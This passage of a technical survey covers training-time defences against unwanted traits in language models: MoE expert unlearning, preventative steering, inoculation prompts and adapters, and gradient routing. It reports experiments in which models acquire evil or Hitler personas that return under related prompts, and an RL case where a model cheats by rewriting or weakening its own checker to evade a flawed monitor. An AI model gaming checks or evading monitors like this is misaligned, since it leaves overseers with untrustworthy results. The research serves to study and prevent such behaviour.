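| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Before unlearning | 0.490 | 0.567 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Ordinary unlearning | 0.313 | 0.372 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Selected experts only | 0.249 | 0.534 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | TRACE | 0.264 | 0.554 |

Selecting the experts accounts for about 98 per cent of the improvement in general accuracy in Qwen1.5-MoE and 89 per cent in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Reweighting added only one or two points, and accuracy on hazardous questions also rose slightly. Reweighting mattered more when the task was to forget the *Harry Potter* books, where it raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's score on retained knowledge from 55.2 with selection alone to 66.0. This is above the original model's 62.5 because the model also learned from the retained text during unlearning.

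TRACE updates only the selected experts, so its routers keep their original weights. General accuracy stayed close to the original model's, whereas it collapsed in GRIP's experiment with frozen routers. The studies used different models and unlearning methods, but the number of experts that could change probably explains much of the difference. When only a few experts change, the vectors that reach later routers should drift less. Frozen routers may therefore work well enough if the rest of the training is also restricted. TRACE's scores come from ordinary questions under the model's own routing, so they can't establish whether it removes the knowledge or merely suppresses it.

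Better retained data can provide much of the same protection. Ordinary unlearning with retained texts about biology and cybersecurity performed about as well as TRACE with general Wikipedia articles. The router sent the specialised texts to many of the same experts as the hazardous texts, so the retained data protected those experts. Developers could check for this overlap before unlearning by comparing which experts the router selects for each dataset.

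None of these studies tested a frontier-scale MoE. The largest model in both the unlearning experiments and Liang and colleagues' restoration tests was Mixtral 8x7B, with 47 billion parameters. Larger models may have many more experts per layer, which could create more ways for training to reroute a request, or could spread each piece of knowledge across so many experts that rerouting has little effect.

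## Temporary training components that keep unwanted traits out of a model

When training data contain an unwanted trait along with something useful, developers can supply the trait during training through a temporary component, such as a steering vector, a prompt or an adapter. This reduces the pressure on the permanent weights to learn the trait. Developers then remove the component before deployment. The method is an alternative to relying on unlearning after training.

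A calculation with two numbers shows how this could work. Let the strength of the trait in the model's output be $b + c$, where the permanent weights supply $b$ and the temporary component supplies $c$. If the training data show the trait with strength 4, then

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}(b + c - 4)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial C}{\partial b} = b + c - 4$$

Without a temporary component, $b$ starts at 0 and training raises it to 4. With $c = 3$, the initial slope is a quarter as steep and training stops at $b = 1$, so the trait has strength 1 once the component is removed. With $c = 6$, the slope changes sign and $b$ ends at −2, so the weights counteract the trait.

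In effect, the developers deliberately give the model an architectural shortcut. Removing the component is then a restoration test, and the method works if the unwanted trait disappears and the useful skill remains.

### Steering vectors and inoculation prompts

*Preventative steering* adds a vector to the residual stream during training:

$$\tilde h = h + \epsilon v$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream at a chosen layer, $v$ is a vector that makes the model express the trait, and $\epsilon$ sets its strength. To find $v$, researchers usually take the model's average activations on answers that show the trait and subtract its average on answers that show the opposite. Instead of a vector, *inoculation prompting* adds an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples.

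Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in the reinforcement learning of production models. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that this reduced the emergent misalignment that comes from *reward hacking* (earning a high reward in ways the designers did not intend) by 75 to 90 per cent.

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on "evil" answers, such as advice on manipulating people. A judge model scored the fine-tuned model's own answers from 0 to 100. To compare the methods at similar strengths, they also made a version of the data written entirely in capital letters, and chose settings at which the model still learned about half of the harmless habit of writing in capitals.

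| Measure | No defence | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil score after strongly evil data | 91.7 | 33.3 | 31.6 |
| Evil score after moderately evil data | 34.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Use of capital letters | 99.4% | 50.8% | 54.8% |

Stronger settings of either method blocked the evil trait almost completely, but they blocked the capitals too. So neither method is very selective, at least when both traits appear in every training example.

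The defence does not seem to work only because the model associates the evil answers with an unusual context that is missing later. If it did, any vector or prompt should work, but a random vector of the same length left 98 per cent of the trait in place. A vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and neutral instructions each left 95 per cent. Prompts that asked for sycophancy were less predictable, with evil scores from 12.1 to 84.0 depending on the wording. Context does play some part, because most of the evil behaviour that remained after either defence disappeared when the system prompt at test time differed from the one in training.

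The methods differ most on a model that already has the trait. Grant and colleagues further trained a model on the same strongly evil data it had already been trained on. Compared with undefended training, steering lowered the final score by 61.0 points and prompting lowered it by 0.7. The two-number example suggests why. If $b$ is already 4, a vector with $c = 3$ raises the total to 7, and training lowers $b$ to 1 to bring it back to 4. An instruction to be evil probably changes little in a model that is already evil, so $c$ is close to zero and training has almost no excess to correct by lowering $b$.

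The prompting results also depend on how many prompts the developers use. Grant and colleagues drew each prompt at random from a set of three, whereas earlier studies used one fixed prompt. Training on sycophantic data gave a score of 94.1 with no defence, 41.1 with the set of three prompts, and 5.6 on average with single prompts. Single prompts lowered the score of a moderately evil model from 34.3 to about 26, but steering lowered it to 2.1.

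### Why the gradient account is incomplete

Grant and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the trait vector and the direction in which gradient descent would move the residual stream. A positive value means that training would strengthen the trait. The similarity was 0.0122 without a defence, 0.0023 with inoculation prompts and −0.0214 with steering. Prompting therefore brought the push towards the trait nearer to zero and steering reversed it, much like $c = 3$ and $c = 6$ in the example.

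The sign of this push matters. With the gradient forced along the trait vector to weaken the trait at every layer, one pass through the evil data gave a score of 0.5 instead of 90.0. With the gradient forced to strengthen the trait, even ordinary data gave a score of 97.7, though the answers also became much less coherent.

But removing only the gradient's component along the trait vector had much less effect. The table gives evil scores after one pass through the data.

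| Defence | Ordinary gradient | No gradient along the trait vector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 89.6 |
| Steering | 23.6 | 43.2 |
| Prompting | 1.2 | 1.1 |

The first row shows that a model can learn the trait almost fully with no push along the trait vector. Prompting moves this push to zero, but that can't be how it protects the model. Under the same treatment, steering kept about 70 per cent of its protection and prompting kept all of it. One way the trait can still grow without that push is through neurons that already write along the trait vector, because training can make them more active for other reasons.

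The size of the gradient change is also a poor guide to how well a defence works. In Llama 3.1 8B, prompting changed the gradient less than steering did, yet it left an evil score of 0.9, compared with 55.8 for steering. In Qwen2.5-7B, a vector for hallucination (making up facts) changed the gradient strongly but lowered the hallucination score only from 99.3 to 86.0.

Another account is that the temporary component "explains away" the trait. If the component already makes evil answers more likely, the model has less to learn from them. This fits prompting, which lowered the average loss per token on the evil data from 3.70 to 3.36 before any training. But steering at the usual strength of 2 raised the loss to 3.97, about as much as a random vector did. Stronger steering raised the loss further and still protected the model better, with an evil score of 2.8 at a strength of 9.

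The loss and the gradient are closely related here. Because steering adds the same vector at every token $t$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dC}{d\epsilon} = \sum_t \nabla_{h_t} C \cdot v$$

The loss is therefore lowest at the strength where the total push along $v$ changes sign. Beyond that point, the vector supplies more of the trait than the data contain, so the loss rises and training pushes the model in the opposite direction along $v$. In the experiment, the sign changed at a strength of about 0.75.

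A model trained with a strength of 1 still reached an evil score of 63.3, although in the two-number example nothing would be left to learn at that strength. The push along one vector at the start of training evidently misses much of how the trait develops, and neither method has been fully explained yet.

The measurement is still a useful check before training, and it takes little compute. It correctly predicted that the evil vector would give some protection against sycophancy and that the sycophancy vector would give little against evil data. At a strength of 5, the evil vector lowered the sycophancy score from 94.1 to 59.2, while the sycophancy vector lowered the evil score only from 91.7 to 81.4.

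### Steering away from the trait can make it worse

Pushing the model *away* from a bad trait while it trains can make the trait stronger in the final model. In the example, a component of $c = -2$ makes training raise $b$ to 6, so once the component is removed, the trait is stronger than at any earlier point.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, observed this in real models. They fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5 models on bad medical advice and subtracted a misalignment direction from the activations throughout. Compared with fine-tuning without steering, this raised the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions from 24.2 to 49.7 per cent in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 19.2 to 28.4 per cent in the 32-billion-parameter model. These are averages over three training runs for each size, and the increase appeared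 in every run. Random vectors of the same length never raised the rate above that of the unsteered model.

By contrast, Nadaf prevented misalignment by removing a persona subspace from the residual stream during training, but this also prevented the narrow behaviour. Subtracting a fixed vector leaves the direction usable, so training can compensate by increasing activations along it. Removing the subspace at every step also deletes whatever training adds there, so the model cannot compensate in the same way.

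Drake and Eberstadt instead argue that removing the direction helps when it is a shortcut the model can do without, as in learning to write insecure code, and backfires when it is part of a solution spread across many directions, as in learning to give openly harmful advice. In their code experiments, misalignment fell when they constrained fine-tuning to be orthogonal to the direction. But this differs from steering in both the type of intervention and the data, and Nadaf's method worked on harmful advice. The method of removal could therefore explain at least part of the difference in results.

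### Side effects of steering on refusals

Preventative steering in the recommended direction can also change other behaviour unintentionally. The method was first recommended partly because it hardly affects scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested whether the method also affects refusals of harmful requests. They fine-tuned three models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers, with steering strengths from 0 to 3.

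Steering with the hallucination vector reduced the share of harmful HarmBench requests that succeeded from 61 to 22 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B, from 72 to 4 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B and from 91 to 6 per cent in Qwen2.5-14B. But hallucination, the trait the vector was supposed to suppress, remained at 70 per cent or higher in every model. Most of the change in refusals occurred at steering strengths where hallucination was still above 96 per cent.

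Sycophancy steering had smaller effects, and their direction differed between tests. In Llama, the success rate of HarmBench requests rose from 8.2 to 11.9 per cent, while unsafe answers on XSTest fell from 8.5 to about 6.5 per cent. In Qwen2.5-14B, the HarmBench success rate ended where it began, and unsafe answers on XSTest rose from 42 to 59 per cent. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points as the steering strength changed, so testing only general ability would not have revealed these changes in safety.

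Fine-tuning on hallucinated answers had itself damaged the models' refusals, so steering may have produced the large improvements mostly by preventing that damage. Each result also comes from a single training run, so the small changes in sycophancy are especially uncertain.

### Traits that return under related prompts

The main danger of inoculation prompting is that the model still learns the trait but shows it only in some contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code while instructing it to be a malicious, evil assistant. The resulting model behaved well on ordinary questions. But it gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

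Another experiment mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 answers that match Hitler's biography, all to questions that asked for an unusual answer format. When asked for that format, a model trained without inoculation called itself Hitler 31 per cent of the time. Dubiński and colleagues then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without the prompt, seven of them called themselves Hitler at most 1 per cent of the time. Inoculation had worked in nine of the ten, and those nine called themselves Hitler close to 100 per cent of the time when the prompt was restored.

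The persona also returned under "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even under "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite. For the same test prompt, the share of responses showing the persona ranged from 0 to 90 per cent across training runs. The results also depended heavily on the inoculation prompt, and with a different one, only very similar wording brought the persona back.

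This is less surprising given the simplified account of emergent misalignment in the section on dense models, where an adapter acted like a gate that opens in proportion to an input's resemblance to the training examples. If every training example contains the same instruction, the gate can come to depend on features of that instruction, including its form, and a prompt that shares those features opens it again. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) supports this account. The prompts that brought a suppressed behaviour back most strongly were those whose activations were closest to the activations under the inoculation prompt. Similarity between activations predicted the effect better than similarity between the texts. Developers could use activation similarity to choose which prompts to test.

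Much of the evidence comes from models trained on answers that another model had written. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers, which the inoculation prompt already makes likely. To imitate this, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, written either by itself or by Qwen3-32B. With the inoculation prompt present at test time, it gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6 per cent of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6 per cent after training on Qwen3-32B's. When it had trained on its own answers, harmless and opposite prompts no longer brought out any misalignment. Using a model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Including the written reasoning in the training data also reduced the misalignment but did not eliminate it.

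Diluting the bad data has the same weakness. GPT-4o models trained on mixtures of ordinary conversations and up to 90 per cent insecure code gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of standard questions. When a system prompt told the models to format their answers as a Python string, the model trained on the 90 per cent mixture gave misaligned answers 25.0 per cent of the time. Mixing in harmless data weakened the constant offsets in the earlier experiments on narrow fine-tuning, but it may leave misaligned behaviour that appears only when a test includes the right cue.

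### Inoculation adapters

An inoculation prompt is part of the input, so a user can supply something like it later. Riché and colleagues put the temporary component in the weights instead. Their method has three stages:

1. Train a LoRA adapter on data that show only the unwanted trait.
2. Freeze this *inoculation adapter*, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on the real data, which contain both a wanted and an unwanted trait.
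3. Discard the inoculation adapter and deploy the model with the second adapter alone.

During the second stage, a layer with original weights $W$ computes

$$y = Wx + B_{I}A_{I}\,x + B_{T}A_{T}\,x$$

where the matrices $A_I$ and $B_I$ of the inoculation adapter stay fixed and only $A_T$ and $B_T$ change. The deployed layer computes $Wx + B_TA_Tx$.

Inoculation adapters also work for traits that no prompt can bring out. In one test, the training data contained French answers written in a cipher that shifts each letter by an amount that depends on its position in the word. The aim was to teach the model French but not the cipher. An inoculation prompt failed because the model could not use the cipher on request. With an inoculation adapter, the model learned some French without reliably learning the cipher, even though the training data contained no ordinary French words. Adapters also suppressed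 hate speech in a model that refuses to produce it when asked.

Inoculation adapters trained on texts unrelated to the main task's data worked about as well as adapters trained on texts from the same source. But the adapter has to carry the right trait. A random adapter of the same size gave hardly any protection. An adapter for a different trait gave some protection, possibly because the model learned to show its new behaviour only when that adapter was present.

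One variant adds a learned gate that sets how strongly the frozen adapter acts on each token. A second variant also has a complementary gate that controls the adapter learning the task. Riché and colleagues compared all three versions with inoculation prompting, preventative steering and two other methods in nine set-ups, using models from five families. The plain version suppressed unwanted traits strongly but kept less of the wanted ones than prompting or steering. The one-gate version kept about as much of the wanted traits as steering and suppressed more of the unwanted ones. The two-gate version kept more still, but suppressed unwanted traits only about as well as steering. On average, no competing method did better on one measure without doing worse on the other. But the results varied greatly between set-ups, and the confidence intervals were too wide to establish how large the advantage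 is.

The evidence on unintended triggers is clearer. In three set-ups where inoculation prompting left such triggers, Riché and colleagues tried system prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure, shared its keywords or mentioned the subject of the training data. They found no new triggers with the plain adapter. They found weak triggers in one set-up with the first gate and obvious ones in two set-ups with both gates, though all were weaker than those left by inoculation prompting. An automated search for harmful prompts also found none that had more effect on the models trained with the plain adapter, or with only the first gate, than on the original model.

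Gates may explain the ranking by letting the second adapter rely on context. The plain adapter supplies the unwanted trait at every token, so training seldom pushes the second adapter to supply it. A gate can turn the inoculation adapter down for some inputs, and the second adapter may then learn the trait for those inputs. The experiments didn't examine what the gates had learned, so this is only a possible explanation.

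### Gradient routing

The methods so far need a component that already carries the trait. *Gradient routing* lets a component learn the trait during training and controls which weights each example may change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Gradient Routing*. In its simplest form, the weights consist of a part to keep, $\theta_R$, and a part to remove, $\theta_F$, and an example $z$ changes them by

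$$\Delta\theta_R = -\eta\, m(z)\,\nabla_{\theta_R} C(z), \qquad \Delta\theta_F = -\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_F} C(z)$$

The mask $m(z)$ is 0 for examples labelled as unwanted and 1 for the rest. After training, the developers delete $\theta_F$.

Gradient routing is useful because labels are incomplete. With perfect labels, developers could leave the unwanted examples out. In one experiment by Cloud and colleagues, the mask confined learning about the word "California" to a single coordinate of the residual stream in a range of layers. Afterwards, that coordinate was also associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which no mask had covered. They call this effect *absorption*.

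A removable component can limit what the permanent weights learn by reducing the error left for them to correct, as in the race between pathways described in the section on gradient descent. Suppose the component has learned from labelled examples to supply 0.9 of a target output of 1. An unlabelled example of the same kind then leaves an error of only 0.1, so the permanent weights learn little from it. If the training data is filtered instead, the model learns in full from any example the filter misses.

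### How later versions cope with wrong labels

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured absorption directly. Their version, selective gradient masking, also switches off the removable part for some examples of the knowledge to keep, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. The removable part was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 feed-forward units in each layer.

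In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. After the removable part was removed, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens. In effect, less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled text had leaked into the permanent weights, whereas with filtering all of it would have. Leakage stayed at or below 2 per cent with up to 40 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models. Even without a mask, gradients from unlabelled Spanish text mainly changed the removable part, which fits the explanation.

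The removal was also harder to reverse than unlearning. Shilov and colleagues removed knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Restoring it by fine-tuning took 350 steps, as many as for a model trained on strictly filtered data, compared with 50 steps after RMU, the unlearning method from the previous section. The removal required about 5 per cent more computation for the same general performance. However, all these models are very small, and Shilov and colleagues measured losses on text rather than dangerous abilities.

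*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to models of up to 5 billion parameters. Each sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity, gets its own small module beside the main feed-forward block, so developers can offer different users different combinations of modules after a single training run. The paper scores each model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. On children's stories, subjects with their module switched on scored 0.95, close to the 0.96 of separate models trained on filtered data. A typical subject with its module off scored 0.61, compared with 0.65 for filtering. Neither score is near zero because general knowledge of English helps with any story. When only part of the sensitive data was labelled, the modules removed far more sensitive knowledge than filtering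 did.

These methods all require pretraining a model from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to MoE models that are already trained, by moving hazardous knowledge into new experts that developers can delete.

### Routing the updates from a flawed monitor

Wrong labels are especially harmful in reinforcement learning because a model can learn to exploit them. Suppose a model gets extra reward for using words such as "actually" or "indeed" when it states the colour of a banana, and a monitor meant to catch this habit misses "indeed". If the developers subtract reward whenever the monitor flags a response, the model learns to say "indeed" every time.

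Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, built this example and several others to test GRAFT, a method that adds two adapters to a frozen model, one to keep and one to remove. Answers that the monitor flags update only the removable adapter, and all other answers update both. While both adapters are active, the monitor does not affect the reward, so the model gains nothing by evading it. In the small examples such as the banana one, Ward and colleagues also trained the model with only the kept adapter active, and during that training they subtracted reward for flagged answers.

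GRAFT doubles the gradient from flagged answers in the removable adapter and sets it to zero in the other adapter. The Adam optimiser's rescaling would cancel much of this change, so Ward and colleagues base the rescaling on the gradients from before routing.

In their main test, Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles in which the model submits a solution and the code that checks it. The monitor detected only one kind of cheating, replacing the check with one that always passes. When they penalised flagged answers, the model stopped doing this, but about 26 per cent of the time it cheated by deleting the rule that each number may appear only once. With GRAFT, up to 38 per cent of answers during training contained the detectable kind of cheating. After they removed the adapter, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero. On a version of the puzzles that did not allow cheating,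 the model without the adapter had a success rate about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

Two controls show what the routing contributes. When every answer changed both adapters, removing one of them still left cheating at about 22 per cent, so deleting part of what a model has learned is not enough by itself. Training only on separate programming problems with no opportunity to cheat did not teach the model to cheat, but it hardly improved its performance on the puzzles. GRAFT also uses such problems to train the permanent adapter in the state in which developers will deploy it, so this version of the method needs a related task that developers can score reliably.

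Inoculation prompting and preventative steering both reduced cheating in the same test but did not eliminate it, and their models solved fewer puzzles than GRAFT's. In a variant where only half of the puzzles allowed cheating, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT.
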